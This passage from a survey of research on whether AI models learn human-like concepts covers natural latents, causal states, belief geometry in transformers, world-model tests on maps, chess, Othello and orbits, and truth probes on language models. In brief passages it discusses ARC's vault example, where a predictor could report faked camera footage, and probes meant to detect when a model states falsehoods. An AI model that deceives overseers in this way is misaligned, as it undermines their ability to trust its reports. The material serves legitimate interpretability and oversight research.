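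The translation works in only one direction. Carol can't recover the bias from knowing that the first batch was mostly heads, because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 would both make that almost certain. The majority is nearly redundant but is a poor mediator, since it leaves out most of what the two batches have in common. The theorem guarantees a translation both ways only when both parties have natural latents.

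### How much noise a shared concept can survive

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and exact ones are very rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains why, using results from the 1970s. If Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, the bit is an exact natural latent. Now suppose that, 1% of the time, an unrelated random bit replaces Bob's copy. The two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but any variable that Alice and Bob can both compute with certainty contains no information. Whichever bit Alice sees, Bob might see a 0 or a 1, so a variable on which they always agree must have the same value in all four cases.

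Explaining the connection takes more information than the two observations share. If Bob's copy is wrong 10% of the time, the observations share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully accounts for the connection contains 0.873 bits about them. Neither observer can fully recover the extra information from one observation.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) turns this into an equation. Write $I(A;B)$ for the information that $A$ and $B$ share, in bits. For any latent and any pair of observables,

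$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)=\bigl[I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)\bigr]+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The left side is the total failure of redundancy, which is the information about the latent that each observable adds to what the other provides. The bracket is how much more information the latent contains than the observables share, and the last term is the failure of mediation. If a latent explains the whole connection between the observables, the last term is zero, so any surplus in the bracket is a failure of redundancy.

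For two observables that have a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the smallest possible failure for a latent that fully mediates between them is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits for each observable. This failure grows as the observables become more alike, approaching half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1, but it is zero if they are identical. Allowing some failure of mediation reduces this failure, but for nearly identical observables the larger of the two kinds of error can't go below about a fifth of a bit.

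The same half bit appears with the bias of a die, another of Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive examples of a natural latent. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information, however long the runs are.

This is probably a less serious problem for the theory than it sounds. After a million rolls, Alice knows the bias to about three decimal places, and the missing half bit concerns the digits after that. Similarly, two people with slightly different estimates of a temperature can still talk about temperature. The result matters more for a concept that contains only a bit or two of information, such as whether there is a diamond in a vault.

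In the Game of Life example with two sensors, the concept "glider" isn't redundant. After sensor A fires, sensor B fires 100 ticks later only one time in ten, so A's record alone doesn't show whether a glider is on its way to B. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that "glider" translates into the latents of another model of those two sensors, and the simpler model, with its "B is due" variable, has no equivalent of it. If the observables were instead the whole grid at one tick and the whole grid 20 ticks later, a glider in open space would usually be visible in both, and any latent that explained the connection between the two grids would have to track it.

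### Objections, and the answers so far

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, criticized an earlier stage of this work. It objected that several central claims had only informal proofs, and that the main theorem concerned information that survives over infinite distances. This leaves out information that is useful nearby, such as a gear's speed of rotation, which noise would erase long before it reached another galaxy. *Natural Latents* answers both objections with a full proof and error bounds for finite observables.

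Another unanswered objection is that Alice and Bob might divide the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$ differently. The 2025 theorem assumes they don't. Imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a wall, equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the observables are the two positions, each reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. The midpoint reveals the side and the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Both descriptions contain the same information, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between them. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables that are separate in space or time, which is sensible for gases and grids but less obviously right for text.

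Jenner and his co-authors also point out that information theory doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Much of cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored an encrypted version of Alice's latent, hers would be a function of his, as the theorem requires, but she might need longer than the age of the universe to decrypt it. So even when a translation exists, a trained probe may not be able to compute it. ARC has the same worry about direct translators.

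The critique also points out that the mathematics doesn't explain why people name some natural latents and not others. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, because one can estimate either from any small piece of the gear. Any weighted sum of the two is also redundant, yet people have words for speed and temperature but not for the sums. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited room for intermediate results will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that explain a connection. This is plausible, but it is an intuition about learning and not part of the theorem, and it would apply equally to $(z_1,z_2)$ and $(w_1,w_2)$.

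Translation can also fail if Alice and Bob agree only approximately about the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell themselves showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a channel carries million-bit messages. Alice is nearly sure that the channel works, so the output equals the input. Bob is nearly sure that it is broken and the output is random. Each allows a chance of one in $2^{50}$ that the other is right. By the usual measure, their probability distributions are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny for messages of this length. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

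The example shows that a small difference in average predictive score isn't enough for the guarantee, although one could object that Alice and Bob don't really agree in it. They would bet very differently on the next message, and a single message that came through intact would be overwhelming evidence for Alice's view, which Bob would then adopt. Wentworth and Lorell have a partial repair that uses a particular method of constructing latents, which involves resampling each observable given the others. Alice and Bob then still disagree about which latent values are likely, but they nearly agree about what each value would imply for the messages. The known error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

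The 2025 theorem requires latents that the data almost completely determine. Latents that include some randomness of their own are easier to find, so it would be useful to know that whenever an approximate natural latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this in 2025, but a step in the proof was invalid. In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* still treated the general question as open. The post with the failed proof now has a note announcing a new proof.

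### A translation can preserve a mistake

A concept can be translatable without being accurate. Alice and Bob have to agree about the observables, and each latent has to mediate in its owner's model, but neither model has to be right about the world. If both wrongly believe that a coin's flips are independent given its bias, "bias" translates perfectly between their models, even if someone is controlling the coin with a magnet.

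This matters in ARC's vault example. Suppose two cameras record footage $X_1$ and $X_2$. If a thief can put a picture in front of both cameras, neither camera's footage determines whether the diamond is in the vault, so a person's latent "the diamond is in the vault" isn't redundant, although it looks redundant at first. Each camera's footage does determine whether there appears to be a diamond. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for this appearance, which is the variable that the human simulator reports, but not for the diamond's actual presence.

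We could include more observables, such as the weight on the diamond's stand or what an inspector finds the following week. If a thief can't fake these, the diamond's presence becomes redundant across them and the guarantee applies. But then people could also check the diamond themselves. ARC's hard cases are those where the predictor's internal state tracks something that no available observation reveals. Natural latents are most helpful for concepts like temperature, where evidence is abundant in many places and almost nobody is trying to fake it.

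### What perfect prediction requires

The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they have latents which explain the data. Other work starts from good prediction alone and identifies the information a predictor must have. The central result is in Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001). For a process that produces one symbol after another, Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call these groups causal states, although the groups are defined by prediction and needn't involve causes in the ordinary sense.

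For example, suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in runs of even length, as in 0110111100. If it has printed an even number of 1s since the last 0, it prints a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. If it has printed an odd number, it must print a 1. The machine has two causal states, "even" and "odd". It is always in the even state after a 0, but it could be in either state after a 1. To find out which, an observer has to count the 1s back to the last 0, which may be a long way back.

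Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any set of internal states that predicts the future as well as the full past does must determine the causal state. For example, a predictor in the same internal state after 01 as after 011 would have to make the same forecast for both, but a 1 is certain after 01 and has a 50% probability after 011. So a network that predicts this process perfectly must have activations that distinguish odd from even. Causal states are also the smallest set of states that predicts perfectly, and the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state.

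Every perfect predictor must have the causal state and the rule for updating it, even though the ambiguity proofs leave open which latents a model uses. In this example, the causal state is also an exact natural latent between the past and the future, because an observer can find it by counting the 1s back to the last 0 or forward to the next 0. Usually, though, an observer can find the causal state only from the past.

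In a network that predicts the machine, the internal state could stand for "an odd number of 1s so far", "partway through a group" or "a 1 must come next", since all three describe the same cases in this data. If somebody changed the machine so that the 1s came in groups of three, the descriptions would no longer always agree. After two 1s, the number so far would be even, but the group would be unfinished and a 1 would still have to follow. The theorem doesn't show which description the network's state would continue to track.

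Causal states are also much finer than most human concepts, because they keep every difference that affects any prediction. Two weather histories belong to different causal states if they give even slightly different chances of rain next Thursday. The concept "storm" would group very many causal states together, and minimality doesn't favour one such grouping over another.

### Belief states in small transformers

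Many processes produce symbols that only partly reveal the hidden states behind them. For example, a machine might have three hidden states, A, B and C, each of which prints certain symbols more often than others. Even an ideal observer can only assign probabilities to the states, such as 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot them as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence. An observer who always knows where the point is can make the best possible predictions.

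In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether networks contain this point. They chose a three-state process for which the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next symbol without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe from its activations to the triangle, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

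In another process, some pairs of beliefs gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next symbol still represented these beliefs differently, although they had to combine activations from several layers to see this. A likely reason is that the difference becomes useful for prediction a few symbols later.

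These networks were tiny, and the researchers knew which process had produced the data. Later, in 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, produces a distorted version of the ideal geometry at an intermediate stage. A transformer processes all the positions in parallel, so it can't simply update a belief one symbol at a time. Also that year, Paul Riechers and colleagues studied processes that can be described much more compactly with the mathematics of quantum states than with ordinary hidden states, and found that the networks' activations matched the more compact description.

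This last result means that a researcher could look for concepts the network doesn't use. If she assumed that the data came from ordinary hidden states, she would look for the probabilities of those states, and might need infinitely many of them. The network could predict just as well with a few numbers that aren't probabilities of those states. Even in the three-state example, the probabilities of A, B and C are only one way to label positions in the triangle. As with the discs, rotating or stretching the axes doesn't change the information. The experiments are good evidence that predictive training can produce the right information and the right way of updating it, but the researchers chose the names A, B and C.

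### What capable agents must contain

A model can predict a fixed stream of data without identifying what causes what, as with the valve and the alarm. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied systems that act. They proved that if an agent makes optimal decisions in an environment, and still does so under a wide enough range of interventions, its decisions determine the environment's causal structure. If the agent is only close to optimal, its decisions determine an approximation of that structure. The main proof covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the other variables that affect its reward.

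Suppose someone forces the valve open and offers the agent bets on whether the alarm is on. If the valve affects the alarm, the chance is 80%, so the agent should accept any bet that is favourable at 80%. If the alarm affects the valve, or a hidden controller affects both, the chance is 50%, and it should refuse many of those bets. We can find the probability the agent is in effect relying on from the odds at which it switches from accepting to refusing. Repeating this with the alarm forced on distinguishes all three causal models. An agent that bets well in every case must have got the causes right, even if nobody can find them in its activations.

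In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door works 70% of the time. We ask the robot to make 100 attempts and let it choose between two goals, "succeed at most $k$ times" and "succeed more than $k$ times". An ideal agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is below about 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is above it, so we can infer the 70% success rate from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches.

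This method also works when the agent is imperfect. Suppose we know only that its chance of reaching its goal is always at least half the best possible chance. It would still have to switch somewhere between about 68 and 72, because outside that range one option is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other. Richens and colleagues show that this method can recover all the environment's transition probabilities, and that the estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer. The result doesn't hold for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing those probabilities.

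These theorems answer one version of the worry that a model can be wrong even when its predictions are correct. An agent can't be good at a wide enough range of tasks while relying on the wrong transition rules. But the agent "contains" the right rules only in the weak sense that the method can recover them from its choices. The method would work equally well on an enormous table that listed the right choice for every goal, and Li and colleagues would not want to say that such a table had a model of anything.

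The theorems also assume that the variables are given. In the 2024 paper, the task description already lists the variables that the causal structure relates, and in the 2025 paper, the agent observes the full state of its environment. If each state were an entire Life grid, a researcher could use the agent's choices to recover Conway's rules for every cell, but that would not show whether the agent has a concept of a glider, or whether that concept includes gliders produced by guns.

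## Experiments on behaviour in worlds with known rules

The theorems about causal states and capable agents assume a perfect predictor, or an agent with a guaranteed level of skill, but a trained network usually has only a high score on test data. To find out what such a score implies about the network's concepts, researchers build an artificial world whose rules they know, such as a street map, a board game or a simulated solar system. They train a network on sequences from this world and check that it predicts new sequences well. Then they give it tasks on which a correct model of the world would do better than a collection of rules of thumb. They can compare the network's outputs with the true state of the world, so they don't need to look inside it.

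### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, worked out routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "east, north". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them the map. The transformers' predictions were legal nearly 100% of the time, and their routes were usually the shortest. The transformers' activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location.

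But making legal moves is a weak test of whether a model tracks the board, as a variant of Connect-4 shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, then $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%, of the possible positions have no full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, always makes a legal move in those positions.

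Vafa and his co-authors therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after one sequence but not the other, and the model should allow them only where they are legal. The random Connect-4 program passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all sequences alike, but it finds none of the continuations that distinguish two positions.

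By these tests, the taxi networks were far from recovering the map. The researchers also used an algorithm to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. The drawings contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added detours that forced a network to continue from a turn it had not chosen, its ability to find routes broke down.

Vafa and colleagues also proved that a model whose next-step predictions are exactly right after every legal sequence will generate all the legal sequences and no others. A network that implies an impossible map must therefore predict wrongly somewhere, so this is not a case of entirely correct predictions from a wrong map. The detours led the network to places where its predictions were wrong. The study shows that a network can make very few errors on ordinary routes and still imply a badly wrong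 map. It doesn't show that a network contains the map in the drawing, or any map at all.

Reducing one kind of error can make the other worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks on the taxi routes to predict several steps at once. This improved their precision on the compression test but slightly reduced it on the distinction test. A network that treats routes to the same corner more similarly may also start to treat different corners as the same.

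### Searching for a sequence that breaks the model

Ordinary test cases can miss rare errors, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for errors deliberately in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 networks on chess games, using six sets of games and four training methods. They call a network sound if it never responds to a legal sequence with an illegal move. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

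The researchers then wrote a program to play White against each network. It picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the networks was sound, and against one trained in the standard way on ten million random games, the program forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts.

A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable because its games usually stayed close to the ones it had learned from. When games began with openings from its training data, an opponent that moved at random led it to make an illegal move in only 11% of them, and the hostile program succeeded in just under 40%. After random openings of 30 moves per player, the program succeeded in 86% of games.

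Many of the networks also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at move 151, so Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the networks don't use a representation of the board that is independent of the length of the game. But the failure may have nothing to do with chess. A transformer of this type learns a list of numbers for each place in a sequence, and those numbers weren't trained for places that never came up in the data.

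A single illegal move shows that a network doesn't follow the rules exactly, but not which part of the network went wrong. In some cases, the information about the board was right and the prediction was wrong. The researchers trained probes to read the board from the activations, then tried to force errors by making moves that confused the probe. About 81% of the illegal moves that the human-games network made under this attack were also illegal on the board that the probe had read.

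A model that doesn't follow the rules exactly can still be reliable in ordinary use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models (trained them further on new data) to simulate text-based environments, such as a house with objects in drawers. They had AI agents carry out tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In three environments with fairly strict rules, the replayed actions from one model's simulations succeeded 91% to 96% as often as when the agents had worked in the real environment from the start. In an online shop with much more varied text, the figure was 67%. These results are consistent with the chess experiments, because nobody was trying to break the simulations.

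### Consequences that a network fails to draw

If "left" takes you from state 1 to state 2, and "right" always undoes "left", then "right" must take you from state 2 back to state 1. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether networks learn rules of this kind. They made worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions, and left 5% of the steps out of the training data. Every missing step could be deduced from the remaining steps and the rule.

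The standard training task was to predict the next state at each point along a path. Transformers learned 100% of the training steps in the left-right world but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. The researchers then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input, so that a network had to predict where two actions together would lead. Accuracy on the missing steps rose to an average of 96% across three kinds of rule and several kinds of network. Neither method worked for one kind of rule, that repeating an action a certain number of times returns you to the start.

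Even the better method had trouble with longer chains of inference. A transformer got 95% of the missing steps right when they followed directly from the training data. It got 49% right when it first had to work out another missing step, and 15% and then 5% on still longer chains. Training on paths of four actions instead of two raised the 49% to 95%.

The networks with standard training made no mistakes on any step in their data, and their task did not require a concept of opposite directions. A change in the task led networks to learn the rule from the same paths. Detkov and Thomson found something similar when they fine-tuned language models on facts about renamed families. Accuracy on missing facts about grandparents was about 1% with sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and 73% with sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera".

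### The inductive bias probe

These experiments test a network on the task it learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a network learns a new task from a few examples. If it has learned the states of a world, it should generalise from one sequence to another that leads to the same state. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations.

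To apply the test, they give every state in the world a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its state, and then use this copy to label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

No single set of answers is correct, because a state that was missing from the examples could have either label. But two sequences that lead to the same state should always get the same label as each other, and two that lead to different states should get different labels about half the time. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the network gives it after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

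$$\text{R-IB}=P\bigl(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\,\big|\,\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\bigl(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\,\big|\,\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\bigr).$$

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, by treating sequences with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states.

For example, suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line with five positions. We fine-tune a network on four datasets, and it gives these labels to three new sequences:

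| Dataset | "right" (position 2) | "right, stay" (position 2) | "right, right" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two sequences that lead to position 2 have the same label in three of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing each of them with the sequence that leads to position 3 in the same row gives eight pairs. The labels agree in five, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A network that used only the position would score 1 on R-IB and about 0.5 on D-IB. This network sometimes treats position 2 as two different states and sometimes treats positions 2 and 3 as the same state.

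Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that higher is better on both measures. Their appendix and the caption of their main table give different meanings for rescaled scores of 0 and 1, so comparing scores with each other is safer than interpreting them individually.

### Boards that allow the same moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained five types of network on 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then compared this transformer with one that began fine-tuning from random weights.

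| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| No training on games | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on 20 million games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on games made all five types of network worse at telling different boards apart (lower D-IB). It made four of them better at treating identical boards alike (higher R-IB), but the transformer did not improve on this measure.

The models tended to merge boards that had the same legal moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for different boards that allowed the same moves and 0.625 for boards that allowed different moves. The gap was in the same direction for all five types of model. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

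Merging boards that have the same legal moves is like the digit network giving 2 and 4 the same name. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually allow different moves later, so they belong to different causal states. But a transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so it can merge two boards when predicting the next move and still work out the difference later. This makes merging quite an efficient way to do the task. The merged concept works for predicting legal moves, but it doesn't match what people mean by a board position.

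### Planets and the law of gravity

The same researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. They used these 20 billion tokens, or items of data, to train a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for) was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

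According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This is a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers.

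They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out distance. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

The experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that the fine-tuned network wasn't using Newton's law. They also write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search for formulas will often find different ones in different samples of bad predictions.

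A light planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work out that mass from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this in the test with symbolic regression by giving the transformer the true force at two moments in each test orbit. The masses don't change during an orbit, so only the effect of distance remained to be predicted. They also trained a separate network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal something about both masses. Its predictions led to the formula $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is wrong too.

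### Kepler's solution and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the network and its training caused this failure. They added three inductive biases, beginning with spatial smoothness. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Such an inaccurate representation of position would make distances hard to calculate, and forces even harder. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the coordinates themselves as inputs.

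This created another problem. When the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grew quickly, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With this second bias, towards stability, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins.

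The remaining bias was temporal locality, which they controlled by changing the number of past positions available to the network. An approximate rule for the motion of a planet shows why this matters. If $\mathbf r_i$ is its position at step $i$, $\mathbf a_i$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}+\mathbf a_i(\Delta t)^2.$$

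The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. If a network has only the last two positions, it has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. If it has 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler's account of planetary orbits would suggest.

The researchers used linear probes to find out which solution the networks had learned. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ for reading each quantity from the activations.

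| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions represented force less precisely but made better predictions, probably because noise in a few positions has little effect on an ellipse fitted to all of them.

Liu and colleagues show that a fairly ordinary transformer can learn to represent force, but they didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their two-position network would use force to learn a new task. Their suns also all had the same mass, while in the original data the largest had ten times the mass of the smallest. The same network would have trouble with that data, because a planet's velocity can be worked out from two positions, but it would need at least one more to work out how strongly the sun pulls on the planet.

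It seems wrong to call the Keplerian solution incorrect. In this simulated world, a planet orbits one sun and nothing else pulls on it, so Newton's law implies that its orbit is an ellipse. An internal state that gives the length of the ellipse is accurate and well suited to making long forecasts from noisy positions. If we labelled that state "force", the error would be in our description of the network.

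The Keplerian solution is less general, however. If a collision changed a planet's speed halfway through the 100 positions, the first 50 would lie on one ellipse and the last 50 on another, so fitting a single ellipse to all 100 would give a bad forecast. The two-position network could predict as well as before once it had two positions from after the collision. But if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, both networks would fail, since each has learned something specific to the inverse-square law. Liu and his co-authors expect a network that has learned the mechanism to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

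### What fine-tuning measures

One could object that fine-tuning shows what a network can easily reuse, which may differ from what it represents. Some of the Othello results support this objection. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on more natural questions about the board, such as whether it has more black discs or white ones. The transformer trained on games answered this correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. It also did better on two other questions. Training on games had evidently given it something useful for questions about the board, although it scored no better on R-IB and much worse on D-IB.

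The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions, and gives correlations of up to 0.97, but without their signs. The correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.96 for accuracy on a question about the edge of the board, so networks with better scores did worse on it. One extreme case, a recurrent network not trained on games, accounts for much of this, but the correlation is still negative without it. At least for Othello, these scores are not good evidence of how well a network will learn other tasks.

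Random labels may also lower the score of a network that has a good concept of the board. A person who learns that one board has the label 1 might well guess 1 for another board that differs by a single disc, which would lower their D-IB even though they could see the difference. A low R-IB is harder to explain this way, since anyone who judged only by the board would give the same board the same label however the game had reached it. Judging by its R-IB, the trained transformer probably relied on something besides the board, such as the order of the moves. But the test used only 210 openings, all made from the same ten moves in different orders, so it reveals little about the rest of the game.

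Vafa and his co-authors could reply that they are testing whether a network uses a representation on new tasks, not whether its activations contain one. People use large pretrained networks as starting points for new tasks, and a representation that the network doesn't use won't help with those. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but a poor result can't show that a concept is absent. For example, the researchers gave three commercial language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts, so the models had probably learned it and failed to apply it.

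Good behaviour is also inconclusive, because a large enough table could produce the same answers. And if a network does well after fine-tuning, it may have acquired the concept during the fine-tuning. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the training sequences contained enough information to work out a certain quantity, but tracking it would have reduced the network's loss by only about 0.3%. Probes couldn't read the quantity at any of the places tested in the trained network. When Vakalis trained the same kind of network on the same data but also trained it to predict the quantity, a probe could read it. A good predictor can therefore lack a concept that contributes very little to its predictions, and a test that involves further training could add the concept. A probe that doesn't change the network's weights avoids this problem.

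## Probing studies: reading concepts from language models

A language model has to predict both true and false statements, because its training text contains both. Its output is therefore a poor guide to whether it distinguishes them internally. Researchers have instead tried to read truth from the model's activations, partly hoping to detect when a model writes something false even though it contains the correct information. Truth is also convenient to test, because people can easily produce thousands of clearly true or clearly false statements.

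### Building a probe for truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical method. They start with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They give each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that processes text in 32 successive layers. At each layer, the model has a list of 4,096 activations for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). They record the list for the final full stop, since information from the whole statement can reach it. For each layer, they train a probe on the lists from 1,116 statements and test it on the other 478.

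Let $h$ be the list of activations for a statement and $\mu$ the average list over the training statements. The probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot(h-\mu)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each activation. Training adjusts only these weights.

Suppose there were only two activations, and training produced the weights 2 and −1. If a statement's first activation is 1.0 above average and its second is 0.5 below, the weighted sum is 2.5, and the probe gives the statement a 92% chance of being true. If the first is 0.8 below average and the second is 0.4 above, the sum is −2.0 and the chance is 12%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

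Poulis and her colleagues score each probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Perfect sorting gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and sorting everything backwards gives 0. For the simple statements about cities, the probes are almost perfect from layer 4 on.

### What a high score could mean

With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 statements, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels on its training data, even random ones, so researchers score it on statements it wasn't trained on. But even a good score on new statements may reflect what the probe learned from its labels. Suppose we toss a coin for each country and label every statement about that country with the result. A probe could do well on new statements about the same countries just by recognising the country. If it does nearly as well on this control task as on truth, its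 score for truth isn't very impressive.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) combined several other controls to test whether a model's activations distinguish coherent statements from incoherent ones. The study paired each original statement with three altered versions and a coherent control, and kept all five together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe could have done well by matching a test statement to a near-copy in its training data.

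The study also tested classifiers that used only the text. Counting tokens gave a balanced accuracy of 54%, and patterns of words or characters gave 49% and 52%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. If these simple methods had matched the probe, there would have been little reason to credit the model with the concept. The author also shuffled the labels 1,999 times within each group of five. The reported p-value of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, is the lowest this test can give, so none of the shuffles did as well as the real labels.

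Small samples are still a problem. Another probe in the same study predicted whether the model itself would label a statement coherent, with 92% balanced accuracy at the best layer. But only 12 of the model's 85 answers were "coherent", and the probe's scores ranged from 75% to 100% across different parts of the data.

A probe can also score poorly even when a model's activations contain the relevant information. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes did little better than chance at predicting a model's final answer from single positions in its written reasoning, but probes that combined activations from many positions succeeded.

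### Negated statements

Labels can correlate with properties that nobody meant to test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined this possibility using probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and they learned from true and false statements on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA 30B, training each probe on all the topics but one and testing it on the remaining topic. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of the statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, which seems to show that they had found something general.

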